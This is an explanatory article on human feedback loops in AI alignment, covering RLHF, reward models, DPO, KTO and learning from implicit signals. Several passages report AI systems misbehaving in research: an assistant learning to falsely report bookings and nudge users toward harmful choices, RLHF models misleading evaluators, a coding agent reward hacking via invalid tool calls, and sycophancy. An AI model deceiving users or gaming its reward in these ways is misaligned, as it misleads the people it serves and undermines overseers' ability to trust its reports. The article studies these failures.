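# Human feedback loops in AI alignment, and whether people can correct systems that learn from their behaviour

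## What a feedback loop between people and an AI system is

A feedback loop between people and an AI system is a cycle in which the system acts, people react, and their reactions change how the system acts next. Chat assistants, coding agents, recommender feeds and some robots learn this way. The reactions range from careful comparisons by paid judges to a thumbs-up, a click, or the time someone spends watching a video. Developers depend on these loops because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write human preferences as a precise function for a computer to optimise. People also normally use the loop to correct a system that misbehaves. Whether their corrections actually change the system's behaviour is a central question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want.

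### Once round the loop

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes every step of a feedback loop in Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users who like a reply can press and hold it to leave a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers used a million records of messages with and without hearts to train a reward model, a model that predicts how people would judge an output. Given a conversation and a reply, this reward model estimates the probability that the reply will get a heart.

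That number then served as a reward, the score that training tries to raise. Training changes the assistant's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible replies. The assistant produced four candidate replies to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and an update made the best-scoring one more probable. Training a policy on a reward learned from human judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Meta combined the heart reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, then assigned users at random to different versions of the assistant. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than a version trained without the heart reward. It was also noticeably more bubbly, so any hearts Meta gathered from it for a further round of training would have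 been reactions to a changed assistant.

Hearts are a proxy, a measured quantity that training raises in place of what people want. Han and colleagues acknowledge this, and they chose hearts because they were linked to whether people kept using the app, which is also a proxy. Among new users, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week.

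The people in Meta's loop were users, who judge outputs while using the product and for their own reasons. Companies pay annotators to judge outputs by written guidelines. An annotator may compare two answers to somebody else's question and never use the model again, whereas the ratings affect the product that a user keeps using.

A heart is explicit feedback, meaning a reaction that someone gives in order to tell the system something. Han and colleagues call hearts "implicit", but users leave one by pressing and holding a message, which is a deliberate act. Implicit feedback is behaviour that developers read as a sign of preference although the person did not offer it as one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The assistant replies "YES, water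 is wet", and the user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." The user wants a usable answer and isn't trying to grade the reply, but the message shows exactly what was wrong with it.

Messages of this sort are common. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages retried an earlier request and included some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. A developer who learns from hearts therefore gets rather different feedback than one who learns from follow-up messages, even if the users are the same people.

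### Three speeds

A feedback loop can run within a single conversation, through a stored profile or memory, or through retraining the model for everyone. These loops run at different speeds, and many disappointments with AI systems arise because a correction works in one loop but fails in another.

Within a conversation, a user's complaint becomes part of the text that the model reads before it writes its next reply. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a conceptual paper on whether AI systems keep a stable identity, argues that a correction made this way does not carry over to the next session unless some mechanism preserves it. The correction may not even last through the current session. The paper describes assistants that accept a correction and later suggest an equally bad option.

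Users often expect a model to remember past conversations. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) documents people who referred to them as though the model could look them up. One insisted, "no, i gave you the script already". Another said their laptop had died during a conversation about physics, and the assistant offered to continue it despite having no record of what they had discussed. Such a reply makes it harder for the user to discover that the earlier exchange, including any corrections, is gone.

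Stored information lasts longer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes ChatGPT's custom instructions as a way for users to shape the model's behaviour. Other systems write their own notes about a user, or summarise past conversations in a profile that they consult before answering. A correction stored this way can take effect quickly, but only for the user who made it. For example, ChatGPT had long kept using em dashes even when users told it to stop, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen if you tell it not to use em dashes*. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a request in the custom instructions would now work. As Gizmodo pointed out, the default had not changed, and ChatGPT used em dashes as before for users who had not written the instruction.

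Retraining changes the weights for all users, including those who never complained. It used to be slow. According to Lambert, a typical contract for annotators' judgements delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer often throws away much of the early batches. Retraining on data from a live product can be much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding agent Composer on users' behaviour and releases a new version as often as every five hours. For its simpler code-completion model, Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

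Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using complaints made within a conversation, the fastest speed, to train the model, the slowest. A model can usually understand a complaint made in the conversation, but developers tend to discard that information afterwards. Their method calculates how probable each word of the original reply would have been if the model had already seen the user's follow-up message. In the water example, the follow-up makes the superfluous words less probable, and training then makes the model less likely to produce them even before anyone complains. After training on 14,000 real WildChat conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B rose from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions and did not get worse on the other benchmarks they ran. The gain is modest, and a smaller model got worse on hard coding and mathematics prompts. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025),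 in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested a related idea and found that using the content of follow-up messages helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### When a correction is meaningful

Whether people can correct a system depends on more than speed. For a correction to be meaningful, people must be able to notice the fault and signal it, the system must interpret the signal as they meant it, the behaviour must change and stay changed, and the system must not have steered the judgement behind the signal. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the others are met.

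People have to notice a problem before they can correct it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model to book tickets for users simulated by another language model. The booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. They tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error and good ones when it reported success, so the assistant learned to report bookings it had not made. The ratings were sincere, but users who were told that a booking had succeeded had no way to know it had failed.

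That experiment involved no people, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found a related failure with human participants. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, their rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems, although the model had become no better at the tasks. Patient evaluators with more time would presumably catch more errors, but most users don't check answers that patiently.

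Even when people see clearly what they are reacting to, their reactions can train a system to do things they did not intend. Meta's users often left a heart to end a conversation warmly. Some presumably meant thanks for the whole conversation, or goodbye, but the training data attached the heart to the message that received it. When optimisation for hearts went too far, the assistant began producing repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People also seldom leave hearts on refusals, even valid ones, so the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores.

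A user's influence can outlast a chat if the agent has a memory. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested personal agents that write notes for themselves and read them in later chats. In a scripted first chat, the user made a dubious claim, for example that throwing things away is never the right way to deal with a cluttered room. The agents were then asked questions in a new chat to which the claim might be relevant. Across sixteen models, agents relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it, and in 35.6% of runs where they had not.

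The researchers then tested corrections on one of the models, MiniMax-M3. With no correction, 36.3% of its runs in one agent framework relied on the claim in later questions on the same subject. The figure fell to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation, and to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note. These differences are small and come from a single model, but it makes sense that asking for an edit would help more, since a retraction that the agent accepts in one chat does little if the note survives to the next. Even after two turns of requests to correct or delete the note, about three quarters of the saved claims were still somewhere in the notes.

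The condition about judgement is the hardest to test. Williams and colleagues simulated a user who is undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and asks the assistant for advice. If the user goes ahead, the simulation gives them a pleasant experience, and their later ratings of the assistant tend to go up. Through training, the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks and nudge users towards the harmful choice. In the booking case, better information would have been enough to restore an honest rating. Here the user already knows how the experience felt and rates accordingly, but the assistant's advice helped bring about that experience. The researchers call the setup unrealistic. It shows that training can produce this strategy when the reward favours it, but not how often real users' ratings would favour it.

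### Who is gaming whom

People use "gaming the loop" to mean two different things. One is reward hacking, in which a system raises the proxy in ways that do not serve the purpose the proxy stands for. For example, Cursor's agent, Composer, works by issuing calls to tools, such as a request to read a file, and Cursor had been discarding examples with an invalid call from its training data. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. This does not require an intention to cheat, since training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including the use of loopholes. Cursor closed this loophole by counting invalid calls as failures.

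Strategic users change how they react to a system in order to change what it does later. For example, someone might skip a video they would have enjoyed so that their feed does not fill up with similar ones. Williams and colleagues warn that some users may also reward harmful behaviour on purpose, to get more of it. They use the term "gameable" for a different group, users from whom the system can get positive feedback by harmful means. The two groups can look alike to the developer because both leave misleading ratings.

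### From button presses to live users

The earliest versions of the loop drew heavily on animal training. Researchers had used a clicker to teach tricks to real and simulated robot dogs, and a chat agent called Cobot had adapted its behaviour in an online text world to rewards from the people there. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had the agent learn a model of its trainer's approval, so that it could keep acting on the predicted approval after the trainer had left. People watched it play Tetris and signalled good or bad, for instance by pressing a button. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, when most of the self-taught programs in the comparison were still clearing none. The best of those programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, after thousands of games. Knox and Stone also noted a difficulty that persists: trainers raise their standards as the agent improves,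 so the approval it is trying to predict keeps changing.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced approval of single actions with comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long, from Atari games or simulated robots, and picked the one they preferred, usually within five seconds. The software fitted a reward model to their choices and trained the policy on it. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which would be hard to specify with a hand-written reward. Researchers later applied the same method to language models, still with a small number of people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, relied on about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers. OpenAI chose them partly for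 how well their labels agreed with those of its researchers.

Live users, unlike contractors, give the developer feedback for free, as Williams and colleagues point out, and optimising for that feedback suits a company that wants people to keep using its product. Han and colleagues add that annotators following guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for a ChatGPT update that April, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. By the spring of 2026 Cursor was retraining its coding agent on whether users kept its edits. Lambert reports, however, that professional workforces still produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and that some companies use the preferences they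 collect inside their products only to compare models.

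## How reactions and behaviour are turned into a reward

Training requires a number for every reply, but most reactions to a reply aren't numbers. Developers convert reactions into numbers by assuming a model of how people react. If good replies attract a certain reaction more often than poor ones do, that reaction is evidence of quality, and developers can use statistics to estimate how strong the evidence is. The result depends mostly on the assumption about people, which is fairly safe when an annotator compares two replies but much less safe when a user closes the window without comment.

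### Comparisons

People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This is why most RLHF starts from comparisons. Annotators often also mark how strongly they prefer one reply. Some early projects used an eight-point scale for this but reduced each rating to a choice between two replies before training on it.

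The standard way to turn such choices into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each reply a reward r, and the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one reply to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero means people split evenly, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from people's preferences. If 70% of people prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Gaps add up, so the model can predict preferences between pairs that nobody has compared. If 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the gap between A and C should be about 1.69, so about 84% of people should prefer A to C.

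A reward model is usually a neural network that takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs one number, the reply's score. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each comparison, it computes the penalty −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score. The penalty shrinks as the chosen reply's score rises relative to the rejected reply's. If 70 people in 100 chose reply A over reply B, the total penalty is lowest when A scores about 0.85 higher than B. At that gap, each choice of A adds 0.36 to the total and each choice of B adds 1.20.

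Two features of this formula matter for correction. First, it uses only the differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. The model can therefore learn that one reply is better than another without learning whether either is good, and Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a comparison may well be wrong. Second, the formula treats disagreement between people as noise. It gives the same difference in reward when everyone picks A 70% of the time as when 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B.

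### Training on the reward

Developers rarely train a policy to raise the reward alone. The usual objective has two parts:

average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

The second part is the KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. It compares how probable replies from the new policy are now with how probable they were at the start, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The penalty is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy drifts. It is included because the reward model learned from a certain range of replies, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves further from that range. The number β sets how heavily the penalty counts.

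Under the best policy for this objective, each reply's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). Suppose the assistant starts out equally likely to give A or B, and people prefer A by 70 to 30. With β at 1, the trained assistant gives A 70% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds of it giving A rise to about 4,800 to 1, so it almost always gives the reply that 70% of people prefer, even though people's choices are the same in both cases.

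Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needs no separate reward model. The formula for the best policy can be solved for the reward, which equals β times the logarithm of (new probability / starting probability), plus a constant that is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two replies' rewards, so the constant cancels. The developer can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, so that the chosen reply's probability, relative to its starting value, is higher than the rejected reply's. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) chose DPO in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* because reinforcement learning takes more computation and often performs badly after small changes to its settings. However, DPO makes the same assumptions about people, and in its basic form it learns only from a fixed set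 of comparisons, whereas a reward model can score new replies that nobody has judged.

Both approaches need pairs of replies, which ordinary users seldom provide. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, or KTO, needs only single replies marked good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It is based on the idea, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, that people judge outcomes against a reference point. KTO uses the same logarithm as DPO for each reply's implied reward. Training pushes this reward above a reference level if the reply was marked good and below it if the reply was marked bad. The developer can give good and bad marks different weights, which helps when one is much more common.

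### When most people say nothing

KTO still needs someone to press a button. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Meta's users left a heart on about one message in a thousand. To see what a developer can learn from reactions this rare, suppose that users leave a heart on 0.2% of good replies and 0.05% of poor ones. A heart then multiplies the odds that a reply is good by 0.2/0.05, or 4, and silence multiplies them by 99.8/99.95, or about 0.9985. If half of all replies are good, a heart raises the chance that a reply is good from 50% to 80%, and silence lowers it to 49.96%. It would take about 920 silent readers of the same reply to cancel out one heart.

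If every reply without a heart is treated as bad, many good replies will be mislabelled. Suppose half of a million replies are good, but only 1,000 of those good replies get a heart. The other 499,000 will be labelled bad. The reward model could still rank replies correctly if hearts depended only on quality, because good replies would still get more of them. But hearts also depend on the kind of conversation. If users often leave them on jokes and rarely on tax advice, the model will learn to score jokes above tax advice.

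Clicks and copies have the same two problems, which *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls missing negatives and selection bias. Negatives are missing because a user may read a useful answer and have no reason to copy it, so not copying an answer doesn't mean rejecting it. Selection bias arises because people copy satisfying answers to factual questions much more often than satisfying replies in casual conversation. The researchers, several of whom work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, propose a method called ImplicitRM to handle both problems.

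ImplicitRM assumes that a user copies a reply only if they like it and are in a situation where they would act on liking it. From the text, it estimates the probability p that the user likes the reply and the probability t that they would act on liking it. Replies fall into four groups, according to whether the user liked the reply and whether they were ready to act. A copied reply must be in the group where both are true, while an uncopied reply could be in any of the other three. The probability that the user liked an uncopied reply is p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

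Suppose ImplicitRM starts with p at 60% for two replies, and nobody copies either. If one is a factual answer, t might be 80%, and the chance that the user liked it falls to 23%. If the other is a casual reply, t might be 5%, and the chance falls only to 59%. ImplicitRM uses these percentages as partial labels, so it counts the casual reply as 59% liked and 41% disliked. It then updates p and t, recomputes the labels, and repeats.

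The researchers prove that this training is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. That is a strong assumption, because the copies show only the product of p and t. If users copy 6% of a certain kind of reply, they may like 60% and copy a tenth of those, or like 10% and copy 60% of those. Distinguishing these cases requires something besides the copies.

To test the methods, the researchers took three public datasets of rated replies, hid the ratings, and simulated which of the well-rated replies a user would have copied. They then measured how much of the variation in the hidden ratings each method could recover. On the dataset UltraFeedback, treating uncopied replies as bad recovered 15%, the best existing alternative recovered 48%, and ImplicitRM recovered 52%. The three ranked in the same order on the other two datasets. So most of the improvement came from no longer treating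 uncopied replies as bad, a mistake that several older methods already avoid.

These tests used simulated users, who gave feedback fairly readily. The researchers varied the share of liked replies that led to a copy but never set it below 10%, far above the rate at which Meta's users left hearts. ImplicitRM also treats every copy as approval, so someone who copies an answer to show a colleague how wrong it is would count as a satisfied user.

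### Learning from the next message

The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which rescores a reply in the light of the user's next message, needs neither a reward model nor labels. The software puts the new message into the original prompt, with a note that it comes from the future and should guide the answer, and has the model score the old reply again, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The training signal for each token is the change in its log-probability:

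signal = ln P(token, given the conversation and the next message) − ln P(token, given the conversation alone)

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the reply. In the exchange about whether water is wet, suppose the superfluous word "water" had a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.05 once the complaint was in the prompt. Its signal is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. If "YES" went from 0.6 to 0.9, its signal is about +0.4. An update then makes tokens with negative signals less likely and tokens with positive signals more likely. This method can therefore penalise particular words, whereas a heart reaction applies to the whole message. When a user asked for a more formal version of a work email, the strongest negative signals fell on words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just". When the user instead changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, the signals were close to zero.

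The researchers used 14,000 conversations from a curated 3% of WildChat, selected because users in them gave feedback. In these conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written about 50,000 replies that received a follow-up message. The models in training therefore rescored other models' words instead of their own, which the researchers acknowledge makes the update only an approximation. The researchers also tried an equally large random sample of conversations.

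| Model and training data | General chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard coding and maths prompts (ArenaHard-v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, curated conversations | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, curated conversations | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |

The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained the most in general chat but did worse on the hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret what the user's message implies about its reply. This is plausible, because the model learns only from its own interpretation of the complaint, and the update reinforces any misunderstanding. The gains came from the follow-ups and not from imitating GPT-4. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the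 logged replies, its general chat score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

The method can also fit a model to one person. In one test, a language model played users who wanted short, casual summaries, and also judged the results. After only 50 exchanges, it preferred the adapted model's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time. The researchers reversed the users' taste after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adjusted to the new one. The test measured how fast the method can adapt to consistent feedback, but real people may be a lot less consistent.

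### Is the feedback in chat logs any good?

Liu and colleagues found follow-up messages much less useful as a training signal. They collected 20,000 exchanges in which the user seemed dissatisfied and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite each reply in two ways, once taking the user's complaint into account and once using only the original request. They then trained weaker models on one set or the other. With data from WildChat, Mistral-7B scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, when trained on the replies that used the complaints, and 5.8 when trained on the fresh replies. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it scored 32 with the complaints and 52 without them. Training on fresh replies to randomly chosen requests raised the score to 56. Selecting requests that had led to complaints therefore apparently didn't help on WildBench, and using the content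 of the complaints made the results worse.

The researchers suggest a possible reason: WildBench requests spell out what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. A related problem appears in the logs. A user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and then says that it should be vegan. The complaint is legitimate, but a model could wrongly learn from it to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

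Software also has trouble identifying feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message in 108 conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Some users were trying to get the model they were talking to to break its rules and praised it when it did, so training on praise would reward those replies. When the researchers used KTO to encourage praised replies and discourage criticised ones, Mistral-7B improved, while Vicuna-7B stayed level on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench.

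In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is good and the scoring is at fault. They first removed feedback that reflected one person's taste, which left slightly under half. They then asked models to revise the criticised replies with and without the user's message. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, resolved the complaint in 89% of cases with the message and 70% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B resolved it in 53% and 26%. But a third model, acting as judge, generally preferred the revisions written without feedback. Even when only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge picked it just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

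The figures for real conversations are weaker evidence than they appear. "Resolved" means that the revision did what the user's message asked for, and only one of the two revisions had access to that message. A model also decided which complaints were resolved, and its verdicts agreed poorly with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Better evidence comes from replies in which the researchers had planted an error, such as deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. Human annotators agreed well with the automatic verdicts on these replies (a kappa of 0.81), and feedback still raised the fix rate, from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. The judge again overlooked many of the fixes, choosing the corrected reply only 55% of the time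 for the larger model.

Model judges evidently miss some corrections that users would notice. This casts doubt on both the poor WildBench results, which GPT-4 scored, and the gains that Kleine Buening and colleagues report on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, which models also judge. The IFEval gains, about one point, are more reliable because ordinary code checks whether a reply followed the instructions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their finding to hold for training, but they only revised replies and did not train a model. The logs clearly contain useful corrections, but how much they help when used for training remains unsettled.

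### Signals from the body

Some researchers want to skip the message as well and learn from what people's bodies do while they read or watch. Chang and colleagues had 59 online workers chat with pairs of language models and say which of the two replies they preferred. Software recorded the workers' mouse movements and used a webcam to estimate where they were looking. Models that had only the text predicted the preferences with about 55% accuracy, slightly better than chance, because all the replies came from strong models and were hard to tell apart. Adding mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%. Mouse data alone gave 63% and gaze data alone 61%.

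The mouse data did well largely because people have to scroll through a long reply to read it, and they tend to finish the replies they like. But people also read on when they are confused or checking for a mistake, so the data measures reading more closely than approval. Still, 64% could be useful to a company with millions of users who never press a button. Chang and colleagues warn that their work might encourage companies to track people without consent.

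Brain signals can be more accurate but are less practical. When people see a machine make a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained software to recognise this response in recordings of 12 people. Accuracy was between 70% and 90% for most of them and barely above chance for some. The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles, giving it a higher reward when the software thought an error less likely. By the last phase of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm trained with a detailed hand-written reward succeeded in 54%, and one rewarded only for finishing the task, with penalties for collisions, never succeeded. None of the 12 people had watched this arm,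 because the researchers replayed old recordings of reactions to a different robot. The experiment therefore tests whether a noisy error signal can train a policy, but not whether people watching the arm would produce the error response to the right movements.

Faces had already proved hard to interpret. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi pick up passengers and crash into things. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had reason to care how it did, and nobody told them to teach it. Six of the researchers then watched the films, with the objects in the game disguised, and tried to rank the objects from good to bad using the viewers' faces. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.21 with the true ranking, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only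 one of the six did clearly better than chance, with 0.57. The researchers point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

### Every reaction as a choice

Comparisons, copies, complaints and smiles seem to need a separate theory each. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single one. They treat any behaviour as a choice from a set of options, in which people usually, but not always, pick the option that is best by their own lights:

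P(choice) = e^(k × reward of the choice) / the sum of e^(k × reward) over all the options

The number k represents how reliably people pick the best option. With two options and k set to 1, the general model becomes the Bradley-Terry model. To apply the general model to other behaviour, a developer has to specify what options the person had and which of the machine's actions each one corresponds to, because rewards are defined over those actions.

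Switching off a robot, for example, can be treated as a choice between two options. If the person presses the switch, the robot stops and stays still, and if they don't, it carries on. The robot can therefore infer from a press that staying still was better than what it was about to do. Praise and punishment work similarly. People tend to judge a robot against what they expected of it, so a punishment suggests that the expected behaviour would have been better, not that the robot's behaviour was bad in absolute terms. Because each signal is expressed as a probability, a robot can combine evidence from a demonstration, a push and an off switch by multiplying the probabilities.

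The weak point in inferring a reward from someone's choice is knowing which options they chose from. In a comparison, both options are on the screen, but with other behaviour the developer has to guess what the options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when that guess is wrong. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

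The formula shows how the error arises. Suppose the robot is considering two theories: that the shopper values the flashy packet one unit more than the cheap one, or one unit less. With k at 1 and both packets in view, the shopper would buy the flashy one 73% of the time under the first theory and 27% under the second, so the purchase multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 2.7. But if the shopper saw only the flashy packet, they would have bought it under either theory, and the purchase is not evidence for either.

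The same difficulty arises when a user doesn't react to a chatbot's reply. A user who doesn't know that pressing and holding a message leaves a heart hasn't chosen to withhold one. ImplicitRM estimates whether a user would act, which in effect estimates whether leaving a heart was a real option for that user.

Freedman and colleagues used simulated people and robots crossing a grid with lava to test wrong guesses about which options a person had. For each kind of error they tried, the median loss in performance was zero, because the robot's beliefs often shifted without changing its route. Some errors even cancelled out on average. If the person would have made the same choice from the real options as from the assumed ones, assuming too many options helps in exactly the cases where assuming too few hurts, and vice versa.

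The worst results came when the robot assumed people had good options they lacked and also overlooked some options they did have. A person might then pick the best route available to them, but to the robot it would look like the worst one they could have picked, so the robot would infer the opposite of what they wanted.

A small misunderstanding could lead the robot to misjudge what a person wanted. In one test, the simulated person took the word "goal" to mean that every route had to end there, whereas the robot treated the goal as just one feature of the grid among others. The person's best route to the goal ran through some lava. The robot assumed that they had considered avoiding the lava altogether and decided against it, so it badly misjudged how much they minded lava.

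## Why feedback can misstate what people want

A developer can know exactly which options a person had and still misinterpret their choice. Someone may praise a robot for a poor move because its last one was worse, or watch ten more videos while wishing they had gone to bed. These reactions are genuine and the system records them correctly, but they don't mean what the developer assumes. Collecting more data of the same kind will only make the system more confident in the wrong conclusion.

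### Praise and blame as messages

Suppose someone is training a robot dog to walk along a garden path to the house. They give it −1 for stepping off the path, +2 for stepping back on, and +3 for arriving. These numbers make sense as comments on each move, but most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to maximize the total. Stepping off the path and back on adds +1, so four detours add more than arriving does. If the session ends when the dog reaches the house, the dog gets the highest total by continuing to make detours and never going in.

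Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle. It only affects learners that plan ahead. For example, a dog standing one step from the door does best to go in if each step of delay makes a reward worth 20% less. If each step reduces its value by only 10%, the detours are worth more than going in.

People can give feedback that rewards a learner for going in circles instead of reaching the goal. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 online participants to train cartoon dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house, and the other four tiles were garden. Participants saw single moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers then added up the feedback each person would have given a dog that walked most of the path and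 returned to the start through the garden. The total for this loop averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants.

When the researchers asked, 35 participants said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to no feedback at all. Most participants therefore understood that a dog could find such a sequence worthwhile, but they still gave feedback that made the loop's total reward positive.

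In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog improved according to a script, then walked the loop on the last day and still earned +0.67 on average. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports the same two experiments and adds several new ones. In one, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop, and the loop's average value was only +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. So people reduce their praise as a learner improves, and given enough time this may eliminate the net reward for walking a loop. But they never completely stopped rewarding the correct steps, and the researchers checked only one loop.

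The strongest evidence comes from three further studies, with 180 people each, in which participants trained software that actually learned from them. Some of the algorithms maximised total feedback. Others used all the reactions so far to infer what behaviour the trainer had in mind. Both kinds learned to stay on the path. People could easily teach the second kind to enter the house, but the first kind often went back and forth to collect more praise. Algorithms that planned using a model of the grid were harder to train than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding these loops.

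The participants had been told that their bonus depended on the dog's performance, yet they did not cut the rewards that the maximisers were exploiting. The maximisers could have learned the task from different feedback, since every algorithm learned it from a simulated trainer that rewarded only arrival and punished mistakes. The results were similar when the learner was a cartoon child who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

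People seem to interpret feedback as communication when they receive it, too. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

Developers of chat assistants usually avoid these loops by scoring one reply at a time. The problem could return if they add up feedback over a long conversation. An assistant rewarded for every thank-you could, in principle, earn the most reward by making small mistakes and then fixing them.

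### Judging a learner against its own record

A trainer's reaction to an action also depends on what the learner did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed this with another cartoon dog, which had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. For two rounds, some participants saw a dog that walked straight through the green squares, others saw one that avoided them but took a long route, and a third group saw one that took the best route. In the final round, every dog took the long route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the dog walk through the green squares gave the first step of the long route an average of +9.8. The average was −18.3 among those who had seen the long route before and −10.8 among those who had seen the best route.

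A learner that assumes each action deserves a fixed score can't make sense of this. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback instead resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

advantage = value of taking this action now − value of the learner's usual behaviour

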